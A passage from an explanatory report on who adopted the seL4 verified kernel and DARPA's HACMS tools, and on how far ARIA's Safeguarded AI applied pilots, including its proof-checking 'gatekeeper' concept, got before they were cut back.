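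HACMS provided even less evidence about upkeep, because its aircraft were research prototypes that nobody had to maintain through years of service. The design should make some changes easier. A manufacturer could replace the camera software without any new proof, as long as the replacement stayed in the same partition with the same connections. After changing the architecture, engineers could rerun AGREE, then use Resolute to regenerate the assurance case and Trusted Build to regenerate the system. Changes to seL4 itself could still take specialists months. DARPA's later PROVERS programme aims in part to reduce the work of repairing proofs, an acknowledgement that this burden remained. DARPA also argues that long-term savings make up for the higher initial cost of formal methods, but the HACMS tests did not measure any such savings.

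Aircraft software also changes for reasons unrelated to security. During the programme, Boeing moved the helicopter's flight control software to VxWorks, which increased it from 20,000 to about 40,000 lines. A manufacturer with a long-lived product would need to know how well the models and proofs can be kept up to date through changes that large.

HACMS did not take either aircraft through civil certification. Civil aircraft software has to meet a standard called DO-178, which prescribes a careful development process and greatly increases costs. Even CompCert, a finished commercial product, still needed DO-178 qualification before aircraft makers could rely on it, and work on that was under way in 2017. Fisher and colleagues suggested that manufacturers could redirect some of the effort spent on DO-178 to verification, which might improve quality and even save money.

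Resolute's assurance cases might help persuade a certifier, since they link each claim to its evidence. DARPA also expects formal methods to automate parts of the process of authorising US military systems to operate. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the civil aviation standard DO-178, already let manufacturers replace some testing with formal analysis. But they still had to show that their proofs met the standard's requirements, and a successful attack test could not show that. HACMS did not measure how much certification work its proofs would have saved.

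## Who adopted the HACMS tools, and who paid

DARPA's claim that HACMS tools passed into defence and commercial use is accurate if trials and further research count as use. The claim is much weaker if use means putting the tools into a finished product without a research grant. One carmaker and a few smaller companies have done that, but they used seL4, which existed before HACMS began.

The non-profit seL4 Foundation looks after the kernel and publishes examples of its use in *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*, which presents the HACMS quadcopter and helicopter as technology demonstrations, separate from commercial products. The table lists the best-documented adopters of seL4 or of DARPA's later proof tools, including some that have only run trials.

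| User and product | Date | Stage | Who paid | Part played by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, undisclosed systems | 2016 onwards | In use | UK government | Main attraction |
| US Army, self-driving transporter truck | 2017 | Demonstration | DARPA | Purpose of the trial |
| NIO, ONVO L60 electric car | 2024 | On sale | NIO | One reason among several |
| MEP, voice system for air traffic controllers | By 2025 | On sale | Probably MEP | Isolation and reliability |
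| Collins Aerospace, RapidEdge drone software | 2025 | Simulation | DARPA | Purpose of the project |
| US Air Force, MQ-9 Reaper drone | 2025–2027 | Trial | DARPA and the Air Force | Security and faster testing |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, satellite software | 2026 | In development | US military research funds | Security |
| DornerWorks, Throwbot 3 reconnaissance robot | 2026 | Demonstration | Not disclosed | Isolation |
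| Kry10, operating system for connected devices | By 2026 | On sale | Kry10 and its customers | Main selling point |
| Neutrality, Atoll cloud hypervisor | 2026 | In development | Neutrality, with public money for some proofs | Main selling point |
| ABB, control systems for energy and transport | 2026 | Evaluation | Probably ABB | Isolation, easier recertification |

Much of this information comes from users and suppliers, who have reason to present seL4 favourably and sometimes cannot discuss military customers.

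The design and programming tools that the HACMS team used alongside seL4 have fewer known adopters. DARPA's next programme also used AGREE, which checks the contracts between components, but none of the civilian products in the table is known to use AGREE, Resolute or Ivory. The commercial half of DARPA's claim therefore rests mostly on seL4, a kernel that Australia paid for.

### Trucks, satellites and research awards

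DARPA says that since the helicopter test it has applied HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but the trucks appear to have been part of HACMS itself. Trustworthy Systems lists an army heavy equipment transporter with an autonomous driving kit as one of the HACMS ground team's two demonstration vehicles. The Army's vehicle research centre took part, but the demonstration was DARPA's and ended with the programme in April 2017.

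The satellite work has gone further. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory built a flight-software platform on seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes how the engineering firm DornerWorks is making the platform easier to adopt. A satellite operator will be able to run all its old software in a virtual machine on seL4, then move one application at a time onto the secure platform. The operator will have a working system throughout, which removes one of the main objections to switching. But SpaceWERX, the Space Force's innovation arm, is paying for this work through a small-business research award. Awards of this kind have kept some companies going without other customers.

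DARPA also paid for much of what a company would need before it could build a product on seL4. Martin lists the projects in *Secure, Adaptable, Resilient, and Capable Systems (SARC)*. One award helped Real-Time Innovations, a software company, adapt its commercial messaging software to the kernel. Another set up a US centre to train engineers and collect example code. Both organisations were still working with seL4 in 2026, so the awards had some lasting effect. Real-Time Innovations is now helping to run the software of army ground robots on seL4, though the project has produced only proofs of concept so far.

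*Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), written by officers who want the Army to use formal methods, describes a decade of successes in the field as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". Colonel Trent Mills advises DARPA's director on behalf of the Army, so he has no obvious reason to understate the results. One of the paper's examples is a 2024 test on a light off-road vehicle, but it came from a DARPA programme separate from HACMS, for repairing software whose source code has been lost.

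### RapidEdge and the Reaper

Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, leads a team in PROVERS, the DARPA programme that aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports the team's first result with a Collins product, RapidEdge, which is software that lets several drones carry out a mission together with little help from an operator. The team ran RapidEdge unmodified in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. In a simulation that included the real type of processor, the drones completed a surveillance mission and behaved as they had in an earlier flight demonstration.

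The HACMS team took the same first step with the helicopter when it put seL4 underneath the existing mission software. The benefit at this stage is limited, because an attacker who breaks into RapidEdge can still take over everything in its virtual machine, though with only one permitted channel to the outside. Collins plans to add a firewall and a monitor that the attacker can't reach.

Collins also ran into a limit of the proofs, which cover only a version of seL4 that uses one processor core. RapidEdge needs several cores to run at full speed, so the engineers had to run two RapidEdge applications on separate simulation computers.

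Thirteen years after HACMS began, DARPA was still paying for Collins, which had led its aircraft team, to try seL4 under one of the company's own products, RapidEdge. But Collins may become a real customer, because RapidEdge has a purpose apart from DARPA's research, and the Air Force competitions that Howell and colleagues studied worked best when companies could adapt something they were already developing. A good test will be whether Collins keeps seL4 in RapidEdge after the contract ends, when it would have to pay for support and for moving to new flight hardware.

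The MQ-9 project involves the Air Force's own money. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the Air Force would apply formal methods to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone made by General Atomics. The project is part of DARPA's Capstone programme, in which each service spends about 24 months trying the tools on a system it already operates. The Army, the Navy and NASA also planned projects.

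The Air Force mainly wants to upgrade software faster. Testing a typical upgrade for an older weapon takes 12 to 18 months, and the Air Force hopes engineers can do some of the checking while they write the code. This is a more ordinary reason to buy proof tools than fear of hackers, and it could still apply if the threat changed. But the Air Force chose the MQ-9 because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles there than elsewhere, so good results would be weaker evidence about a fighter aircraft, or about a programme office that doesn't want to take part.

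The project will also test DARPA's later tools more than those from HACMS. HACMS researchers rewrote critical code from scratch, whereas the MQ-9 tools analyse existing code and generate models from it.

DARPA says the Capstone projects are jointly funded but doesn't give each side's share. The stated goal in DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* is "to fund the transition" of its tools to the services. If DARPA has to pay a service to adopt a tool, the adoption shows that the service is willing to try it, not that it would order it. The Air Force's contribution would be better evidence of demand, particularly if the MQ-9 office keeps paying after the project ends in about 2027.

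### Purchases by the armed services

There is no clear public example of a US military service buying HACMS technology from its own procurement budget. The best evidence that such purchases exist comes from Forrest Shull, who heads advanced computing and software at the Pentagon's research office. He counts more than 20 successful transitions of DARPA's formal-methods technology to military acquisition programmes (Shull 2026, in *Provable Security*). He also mentions a 2025 assessment of a product bought with formal methods, which found benefits for cost, quality and schedule.

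Shull names none of these programmes. Some may have paid for verified equipment, and secrecy could explain why nobody has identified them. Gernot Heiser also writes in his 2026 survey *seL4* that national security systems now use the kernel. But DARPA has used "transition" for studies that ended in a report and for tools that went to the armed services for "further maturation", meaning more development. The figure of 20 could therefore include anything from a working weapon to a trial that led to no further use.

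In a report on the 2026 defence authorisation act, the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal-methods research into production. This suggests that the services were not routinely buying proofs.

In May 2026, Shull was still asking an audience of specialists how the government should describe the requirements for such an upgrade and how it would know the work had succeeded. Until the Pentagon has an answer, a purchasing officer can't easily ask for proof in a tender. Shull's office has proposed five levels. At the lowest, a contractor supplies a description of the system's architecture that a tool has extracted from the code. The third level requires evidence of memory safety, the fourth requires proofs of stated properties, and the fifth requires functional correctness and proofs of security against defined threats.

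Shull thinks many programmes could benefit from the lighter of these methods. That may well be the best way to improve a large stock of old software. The first sizeable military market could then be for automatic checks, and most buyers might never go on to the kind of proof used for seL4.

The British government looks more like a customer. The National Cyber Security Centre began studying seL4 in 2016 and has since worked with industry on products and systems that contain it, some of which are now deployed. The centre aims to protect real systems, although it also pays for proofs that benefit all seL4 users. It has published too little for outsiders to distinguish its purchases from its research.

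### Why contractors held back

Kathleen Fisher, then deputy director of DARPA's information office, said in Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* (2025) that defence companies know how to lock their doors and windows and are choosing not to. She thought one reason was that no cyber attack had yet done serious damage to national security. DARPA was trying to convince companies that the technology was ready and that customers were waiting for it.

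Pentagon officials emphasise practical obstacles more. Shull lists a shortage of experts, the difficulty of fitting proof tools into normal development, and the lack of any policy that rewards a company for using them. He also cites a "misconception" that formal methods cost too much and take too long. Oren Edwards, the chief engineer of the Air Force division responsible for the MQ-9, also blames a false belief that new digital methods need massive investment before they show results.

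Contractors may be right about the cost, however, and the Pentagon itself seems unsure how high it is. One of the three parts of Shull's own strategy is to measure the costs and benefits of formal methods, and the Capstone projects are meant to establish how much money, time and expertise adoption takes.

A contractor may also have a sound commercial reason to ignore proof. Suppose two companies can each build a radio for $20 million, and one would spend another $2 million verifying it. If the tender does not mention proof and the lowest price wins, the company that verifies loses the contract, even if verification would save the military $10 million in later repairs. Training and better tools would reduce the extra $2 million, but only a change in the tender would reward the company for spending it.

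Technology chiefs from defence companies seem to want such a change. At meetings with DARPA and the Pentagon in 2024 and 2025, every participant supported both stronger standards for cyber resilience and demonstrations of how to upgrade existing systems. They risk little by supporting a standard, and the government would probably pay for the upgrades. Still, a standard would protect careful bidders from being undercut.

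The organisers of a panel at the 2026 seL4 summit, where Cofer was a speaker, described the problem as a deadlock. Companies will not invest in better tools without a market, the market will not grow unless authorities require proof, and authorities will not require a technology they consider immature. HACMS was supposed to break this deadlock by proving the technology worked. The attack tests changed what officials believed was possible, but not the requirements in tenders.

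### The seL4 Foundation and its members

Civilian adoption came mainly through the seL4 Foundation, which CSIRO's research arm Data61 and the University of New South Wales set up in 2020 with four companies: Hensoldt Cyber, Ghost Locomotion, Cog Systems and DornerWorks. The trade publication FST described Hensoldt Cyber, a German maker of secure embedded systems, and Ghost, a Californian self-driving company, as the two major international adopters.

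When CSIRO stopped funding the kernel's creators in 2021, the seL4 Foundation appealed for donations and new members. The Chinese carmakers NIO and Li Auto, the chip designer Horizon Robotics and the trading firm Jump Trading soon joined at its highest membership level (seL4 Foundation, 2021), and Lotus Cars followed. These companies paid for membership without a DARPA grant, which is evidence of commercial interest. But membership can also be a cheap way to follow a technology that a company may never use.

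Several early commercial efforts failed or changed. Ghost, which had aimed to put a formally proven system in cars for millions of drivers, shut down in 2024. Riverside Research, a non-profit that works for the US military and intelligence agencies, bought Cog Systems in 2025. Hensoldt Cyber built its own operating system on seL4, but the seL4 Foundation does not include it in its current examples of products. DornerWorks remains active, largely in defence. The Foundation's list of members is a poor guide to who still pays, because it will not be updated until the Foundation has finished becoming an independent Swiss association.

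That move also weakens DARPA's claim that the Linux Foundation's alliance with seL4 is a sign that verified software is becoming widely adopted. The Linux Foundation hosted the seL4 Foundation but was not a customer, and the seL4 Foundation is now leaving that host.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*, membership fees pay for the kernel's maintenance and development. In a survey, Heiser credits the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and DARPA with supporting its verification. Germany's cybersecurity agency is funding proofs for multicore processors. Companies are thus helping to maintain the kernel, while governments are paying for most of the new proofs, as one would expect if proofs of a free kernel are a public good.

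One exception came in 2021, when Hensoldt Cyber paid for a proof that the compiled seL4 kernel behaves correctly on RISC-V processors. This is the clearest case of a company buying a proof about seL4, and anyone may use the result. The Foundation has since funded work on the tools for such proofs. Galois has also verified a network driver for a system already in service, in a project with DornerWorks. The schedule and budget were tight, so Galois verified the existing C code instead of writing a new driver. The project looks like ordinary paid work, although neither company has named the customer.

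### Companies that sell seL4 products

MEP supplies voice systems that air traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains. It chose seL4 to keep its system running around the clock and to separate the system's functions from one another. Its customers want a radio that never fails, and they pay for that reliability rather than for the proof that helps to provide it. Few of them are likely to care how the kernel achieves it.

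Kry10, a New Zealand company, makes proof central to its sales pitch. It sells an operating system for industrial and other connected devices and says it is building systems for government and commercial partners. Its chief scientist, Martin Dehnel-Wild, previously led the UK government's formal-methods team. He blames much of the slow progress in formal methods on the field's own faults, including exaggerated promises, tools that are painful to use, and a preference for laboratory work over work with customers whose systems keep changing.

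Neutrality, a Swiss start-up, is developing Atoll, a hypervisor meant to give cloud customers a mathematical proof that their data is isolated from other customers on the same machine. If customers pay more for Atoll than for an ordinary cloud service, that will be good evidence of demand for proof. But Atoll will run a separate copy of seL4 on each processor core, and the German government is paying to verify that arrangement. Neutrality is also extending the proofs, so its product will combine private and public investment.

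ABB's interest in the seL4 kernel comes from EU regulation and has little to do with DARPA. The company makes control systems for energy and transport, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to keep updating software that may stay in service for decades. Recertifying a safety-critical system after every update would be expensive, so ABB is evaluating whether seL4 can isolate the certified functions and let engineers update everything else freely. This fits the view that regulation creates buyers, though so far ABB has only evaluated the kernel.

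The Act may soon give verified kernels a more direct advantage. June Andronick, who runs both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed three additions to the draft European standard for operating systems, and the drafters accepted them. The additions would make proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality a recognised way to reduce security risks. Under the earlier draft, the maker of a verified kernel would still have needed to supply weaker evidence, such as the results of an automatic code scan. The drafters had not finished the standard by the summer of 2026, and it would not require anyone to buy a verified kernel.

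There is little evidence that seL4 is used in phones or network equipment. Kry10 has presented a network guard for industrial systems, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi joined the seL4 Foundation to work on secure communicators and drones. The Foundation's announcement, *Next summit will be in Vancouver! Meet its co-chairs* (Brecknell), names an Apple engineer as a co-chair of the 2026 summit, but this does not show that any Apple product contains seL4.

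### What NIO is paying for

NIO is the largest known commercial user. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) describes how two or three engineers began experimenting with the kernel in 2021 and 2022. NIO then expanded the team to about 40 people, and their operating system went into mass production in September 2024 in the ONVO L60, an electric family car. NIO was still showing its system at the seL4 summit in 2026, and launched a new version of the L60 that June.

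Ning Qu, who led the work, said that more than 600,000 NIO vehicles contained SkyOS, the company's family of operating systems. Not all of those vehicles used seL4, because NIO's earlier cars had SkyOS systems without it. In the L60, seL4 supports body control, which covers functions such as locks and lights, but not the software that drives the car.

NIO nevertheless passes the main test of commercial demand, because it pays its engineers without a research grant. If each engineer costs $100,000 a year, the team costs $4 million a year. AutoCango's *Refreshed ONVO L60 Features SkyOS Operating System and Shenji Chip* (2026) reports that ONVO delivered 12,029 cars in May 2026. At that rate, the team costs about $28 a car if every ONVO contains seL4. Although the kernel is free, using it requires substantial spending, so NIO must think it is worthwhile.

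It is harder to tell whether NIO chose seL4 for its proof. Qu cited seL4's strengths in formal verification and safety-critical systems, but also wanted excellent performance and an operating system that NIO could adapt to its needs. Other carmakers accept a microkernel without such a proof: more than 275 million cars contain QNX, a commercial product from BlackBerry. If a QNX licence cost NIO more than it spends on its own team, seL4 would be the better choice even without a proof. NIO would have needed some of those engineers with QNX too, which makes the free kernel look cheaper still.

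The engineers also had to write everything that seL4 leaves out, including file and network services, and Qu's plans for these mention safety certification but not proof. NIO's spending is therefore strong evidence of demand for a good open-source microkernel, but only modest evidence of demand for verification. The evidence of demand for verification would be stronger if NIO paid to verify its own services, or gave up a useful feature to keep its kernel covered by the proofs.

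### Products outside the proofs

A customer who chooses seL4 for its proofs may not get a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only particular configurations. In 2026, all the proofs assumed a single core. Many products also need the version of seL4 for mixed-criticality systems, in which urgent tasks share a processor with less important ones. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* calls this version indispensable for uses such as cars. Proofcraft finished proving it correct on RISC-V in 2026 but still had to extend the proof to 64-bit Arm, which PROVERS was funding.

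Qu did not specify which configuration NIO's cars run. If they use several cores, or the mixed-criticality version on an Arm chip, then NIO is selling an unverified version of the kernel. It may still be safer than most kernels, because it shares much of its design and code with the verified version. But its buyers would be relying on good engineering rather than proof, as buyers of QNX do.

Release 17.0.0 of seL4, published in 2026, fixed security problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs do not cover. Anthropic had reported several of them. It is encouraging for verification that the problems were outside the proved code, but a manufacturer that had shipped one of the unverified configurations still had to install a security update.

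A sale of this kind should count as demand for seL4, but it should count as demand for proof only if the buyer knows and cares which configuration it has. The same caution applies to defence. Collins left part of RapidEdge off seL4 to stay with one core. This made the demonstration cleaner but would not suit a customer who needs the full software in flight.

### What would have happened without HACMS

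The kernel itself would have existed without HACMS, because its main proof dates from 2009. Its creators released the code and proofs as open source in July 2014, during HACMS, and DARPA's interest may have encouraged them to do so.

HACMS made seL4 more useful. It paid the kernel's creators for more than four years, during which they built device drivers and tools for assembling systems from components. They also got virtual machines working on the helicopter, and nearly every later adopter with old software relies on virtual machines. Without that money, the same features would probably have come later, and the group might have lost some of its people. Keeping the group together mattered because most successful deployments, Heiser writes, have involved either the kernel's creators or companies that hired several graduates of his university.

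NIO might well have chosen seL4 without HACMS. It wanted a fast microkernel that it could adapt, and seL4 was free to use. It began work about four years after HACMS ended, when it was hiring for an operating system it needed regardless. seL4's proofs attracted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. HACMS had not paid for those proofs, although its flights may have made the Centre more confident.

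The American defence projects owe HACMS much more. DARPA designed its next programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, to make the HACMS approach repeatable, and PROVERS employs some of the same people. Without HACMS, DARPA might eventually have started something similar in response to growing cyber attacks, but Fisher and her colleagues would have had no helicopter to show the Air Force. So HACMS probably made the most difference to the projects that still depend on research money, and the least to the car already on sale.

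## What ARIA's applied track set out to prove, and how far it got

HACMS tested whether verified systems could resist attackers, and mostly left the search for customers to others. ARIA made that search part of its research plan through the applied track of Safeguarded AI, which was meant to find out whether anyone would use AI that came with mathematical guarantees. ARIA wanted to test this with a working system in a real organisation. It funded nine small pilots, then cancelled the larger second phase that would have built such a system.

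### The claim that nobody would use it

David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad, designed the programme and was its first director. In his original thesis, he gave each technical area a sceptical claim to refute. For the tools area, the claim was that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. For the machine-learning area, it was that training an AI to meet such a specification would never be economically competitive. For the applied track, it was that even if such systems existed, "no one would really use them" because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead.

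Dalrymple thought this claim mattered as much as the technical ones, because a safe system does no good unless people accept it in place of less safe ones. An organisation that kept a guaranteed AI system running in production would refute it. ARIA's call for applied proposals, published on 7 August 2024, made this a stretch goal. By 2028, an operator in a critical physical field would be using such a system in its everyday work, and full deployment across the field would be worth billions of pounds.

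In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2024–25*, the agency's chair wrote that its programmes would reach scale through scientific entrepreneurship, not public procurement. Fisher and colleagues' virtuous cycle, by contrast, starts with military procurement. ARIA's start-ups would have to persuade grid operators or drug manufacturers to buy their products.

### How a gatekeeper would work

AI developers usually test a model by asking it a large but finite set of questions, or by paying experts to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple objected that both methods leave almost all possible situations untested. He wanted a guarantee that covered every starting condition in an infinite family, even if it only set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

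He proposed a "gatekeeper", a mechanism that lets an AI act only where a checked proof shows that its behaviour stays within agreed limits. Suppose an AI decides when the electric cars on a street will charge. The gatekeeper first needs a world model, a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world. Here it would cover the local transformer's capacity, how voltage responds to load, and how much household demand can vary. AI systems would help write the model, but human experts would have to audit it because every later step relies on it.

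The specification then defines acceptable behaviour in terms of the model. It might require the chance of overloading the transformer overnight to stay below one in 100,000. Dalrymple also wanted specifications that compare the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so that a controller is not blamed for a power cut that would have happened anyway.

Next, the AI has to supply a proof certificate, meaning evidence that a simple program can check. One kind, which works for systems with random behaviour, is a function V that assigns a number to each possible state x of the street. V must never be negative, it must be at least 1 in every overloaded state, and under the AI's control it must not rise on average from one moment to the next:

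E[V(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ] ≤ V(xₜ)

If all three conditions hold, then

P(the transformer is ever overloaded) ≤ V(x₀)

where x₀ is the state at the start. An overload can happen only if V climbs to 1. A quantity that starts at 0.00001, never goes below zero and does not rise on average can reach 1 at most once in 100,000 tries. Finding a suitable V may be very hard, so Dalrymple wanted AI to do the searching. The checker only has to confirm the three conditions.

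If the checker rejects the certificate, a backup controller takes over. It might charge every car on the street slowly at a fixed rate, which makes less use of cheap electricity but is much easier to prove safe. A monitor also compares readings from the street with the model, in case the two no longer match.

The guarantee applies to the model, so a transformer with a valid certificate can still burn out if residents have installed heat pumps that the model leaves out. The seL4 proof also depends on the hardware behaving as described, but a processor's manual documents its behaviour, and there is no equivalent for a street's electricity use. After publishing the first version of his thesis, Dalrymple also loosened the standard of proof to admit some methods whose probability estimates are sure to become accurate only as computation grows without limit. A customer of such a system would get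 a well-founded estimate of the probability rather than a strict upper limit on it.

### Whom ARIA would pay, and for what

The call offered £5.4m for about ten pilots lasting 12 to 15 months. Two to four full-time teams would then share the funding for a second phase, which ARIA put at £8.4m in the call's summary and £8.2m later in the document. Each team would have received £2m to £4m to build a proof of concept and then a product ready for use. The applied track would have cost just under £14m, less than a quarter of the programme's £59m.

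ARIA invited product developers to design a system for a particular industry and own what they built. It also invited end users, such as a railway or a hospital group, to tell the developers what they needed, supply data, and help establish how well their current methods worked. ARIA was willing to fund both, so an end user that joined a pilot with ARIA's money would have shown interest but not commercial demand.

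The problem had to meet seven criteria, four of which kept the work feasible. It had to come in a range of sizes, from nearly trivial to beyond current methods. Scientists had to understand it already, so that the difficulty came from the number of parts involved. The predictions had to hold up despite small measurement errors. Applicants also needed data free of systematic bias, or a plan for dealing with it. Balancing a power grid meets all four criteria, while predicting crime probably fails at least the one on bias.

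The other three concerned value. Full deployment had to be worth billions of pounds, there had to be an existing method to compare the new one with, and unreliability had to be what was keeping AI out of the field. This is a sensible way to look for a first market, because it picks out customers with a strong need for a guarantee. It also means that a success would have shown little about the rest of the economy, where companies already use ordinary AI without one.

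ARIA deliberately left verified software out of the applied track. In 2024, it believed that AI researchers already saw verified software as possible and valuable, so funding it would not change their minds. ARIA moved to that field in 2026.

### Eighty interviews about medicines

ARIA chose nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA judged the teams on the quality of their test problems, their understanding of customers, their access to data, their evaluation methods and whether they had found a credible route to deployment. The teams had to write their models by hand or find existing ones, because the programme's AI tools did not exist yet. A pilot could therefore meet all of ARIA's requirements without improving anyone's operations.

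Of the teams, SAILS, which works on supply chains for medicines, went furthest towards customers. It is led by HASH, a start-up founded in 2019, whose platform combines an organisation's scattered data into a single model of how the organisation works. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people working in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of their processes, and picked out the most promising uses for guaranteed AI.

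In ARIA's June 2026 interview *HASH*, HASH's founder, Dei Vilkinsons, explained why such models are hard to write. A process that looks like ten steps on a chart may really have 50 steps and 20 branches. Company data is often messy and omits many of the decisions that keep goods moving, which are known only to experienced staff. Without those people, he said, nobody can build a realistic simulation or test whether an AI is safe in practice.

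Petrinaut, one of HASH's tools, illustrates what a guarantee might look like here. It is an editor for Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place when an event occurs. In a net for a drug factory, the event "release batch" might use up one token from "batch waiting" and one from "test passed". If that is the only way for a token to reach "released", the number of released batches can never exceed the number of passed tests, whatever order events happen in. An AI could then schedule the factory freely without ever shipping an untested batch. But if managers sometimes release a batch by telephone in an emergency, and the model omits this, the guarantee does not hold for the real factory.

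Vilkinsons argued that ordinary AI is not reliable enough for this work. A sales tool can get one name in a hundred wrong without much harm, but a hospital may run out of a drug if its supplier makes mistakes at that rate. At 99% accuracy, a distributor with 10,000 orders a month would get 100 of them wrong. That is a good reason to want something better than an unchecked model, but a weaker reason to want a proof, because the distributor could have staff review the AI's orders, as many companies do with other software.

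SAILS also provides the best evidence of how close any pilot came to live use. HASH wrote in May 2026 that it was working with chemical and biopharmaceutical companies to develop, test and deploy its systems. It did not name the companies or say whether they were paying, and it was looking for more partners. A month later its chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, said that large organisations can be slow to adopt new methods and that the team hoped its pilots would make adoption look like a "no-brainer". Vilkinsons said the goal for the coming year was to move into real-world applications.

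Like the companies that did best in the Air Force competitions studied by Howell and colleagues, HASH already had its own product to adapt. If the medicine companies turn it down, it can sell the same platform without guarantees. This makes HASH more likely to survive, but its survival would be weaker evidence of demand for proof.

### Power, offices and cars

University researchers led the other three pilots that have detailed public descriptions. SAGEflex, at Oxford, worked on the charging-street problem at national scale. Britain expects to add millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its grid, and shifting when they run could do the work of several large power stations. Because a central computer could not easily direct them all, the team studied multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns by trial and error to make its own decisions in ways that also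 suit the others. Thomas Morstyn, who led the project, said the lack of rigorous safeguards was the main reason the industry had not adopted such methods.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the page of Morstyn's laboratory, lists two main results. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) describes one of them, a training method that gives each device its own neural network. Each device acts only on what it can measure locally and doesn't communicate with the others. During training, the devices share a simulated electricity network, which includes the three phases that houses on British streets are divided between. The method can calculate how a small change in any device's behaviour would affect the electricity network.

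GradMAP uses a primal–dual approach to keep the network within its limits. In general, this means training the devices to reduce

cost + λ × (amount by which a limit is exceeded)

and raising the penalty λ for as long as they keep exceeding it. The devices learn to stay within the limits in the situations they train on. This is useful engineering, but training of this sort does not in itself yield a certificate for situations the devices have never met. The project also planned to make its software work with ARIA's gatekeeper, and the laboratory doesn't describe either of its two main results as one.

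The other result is a way for AI data centres to help stabilise the grid. When a power station fails, the grid's frequency drops, and operators pay large users to cut their consumption within a second or so. The Oxford team used reinforcement learning to make such cuts by briefly limiting the power of a data centre's processors. *GridFlexDC*, from the university's commercial arm, Oxford University Innovation, now offers a method matching this description for licence, but doesn't mention SAGEflex or ARIA. It estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre could earn an extra £17m a year in Britain, or €54m in Germany, while delaying computing work by 0.08%.

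This may be the closest any of the four pilots has come to a product for sale. The pitch to customers is income, slightly longer-lived processors and slightly better energy efficiency, with no mention of proof. The income is modest for a gigawatt data centre. Running constantly at that power, it would spend about £700m a year on electricity at an assumed £80 per megawatt-hour, and the British payments would offset about 2.4% of the bill. Slides by Zhou describe a test in which a single graphics processor followed a demanding real-world signal, whereas a gigawatt data centre has hundreds of thousands of these processors.

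Oxford's second pilot, BPAI, examined AI that manages business processes. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker planned to assess such systems with PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of each outcome in a model with random events. Imagine an AI that sends hospital referrals to the right clinic 95% of the time. A reviewer catches a share c of its mistakes and returns them to the AI for another try. The probability p that a patient ends up at the wrong clinic satisfies

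p = 0.05(1 − c) + 0.05c × p

which gives p = 0.05(1 − c) / (1 − 0.05c). If the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, p is about 0.52%, comfortably within a limit of 1%. But if the hospital knows only that the figure lies somewhere between 80% and 95%, the worst case is 1.04%, and the system fails. A hospital that tested the system for a month with an unusually alert reviewer would not have discovered this.

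Yoshida and Parker intended to produce a method of analysis and a set of benchmarks, and to work with industry on applying them. Benchmarks can help customers choose between products, but they do not show that anyone wants to buy a product with a guarantee.

The University of York received £460,000 for SAFER-ADS, a study of how self-driving cars could use the most advanced AI models safely. University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) explains that the team would work entirely in simulation. Engineers already have methods for assessing a component with a narrow job, such as recognising objects. The team wanted to find out what happens to those methods when an AI model takes over much more of the driving. It also planned to write a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough, compatible with existing automotive standards.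 Carmakers have to satisfy regulators anyway, so a safety case that regulators accept might be worth more to them than a proof that meets only ARIA's criteria.

None of the four teams has publicly reported an improvement measured in an operator's real operations, or named an operator that routinely uses its system. ARIA had not asked the teams for either during the pilots, and reserved that work for the second phase.

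### How ARIA changed its plans

ARIA ended the machine-learning track first. It had planned to give £18m to a single non-profit to adapt advanced AI models for writing world models and proofs. According to ARIA's archive of past calls, it first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the proposals were due, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of them. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop at once, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

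Dalrymple gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that general-purpose AI would soon acquire most of the skills the £18m would have paid for. Within a year, general-purpose models were writing proofs about whole libraries, which supports his prediction for software.

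Early in 2026, ARIA announced that the applied track would not go ahead with its second phase for cyber-physical systems and would concentrate on cybersecurity. The pilots could run to their scheduled end.

| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Applied pilots | £5.4m for about ten teams | Nine teams funded |
| Machine-learning track | £18m for one organisation | Cancelled in November 2025 |
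| Applied second phase | £8.2m or £8.4m for two to four teams | Cancelled in early 2026 |

ARIA's explanation had more to do with AI policy than with customers. The agency had hoped to demonstrate a new way of releasing powerful AI, in which a developer would keep its most dangerous models off the open market and offer them only inside systems with guarantees for a particular task. This approach made sense if developers might otherwise hold such models back. By 2026, developers were selling very capable models to the public through ordinary chat services, and ARIA wrote that this had falsified its hypothesis. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

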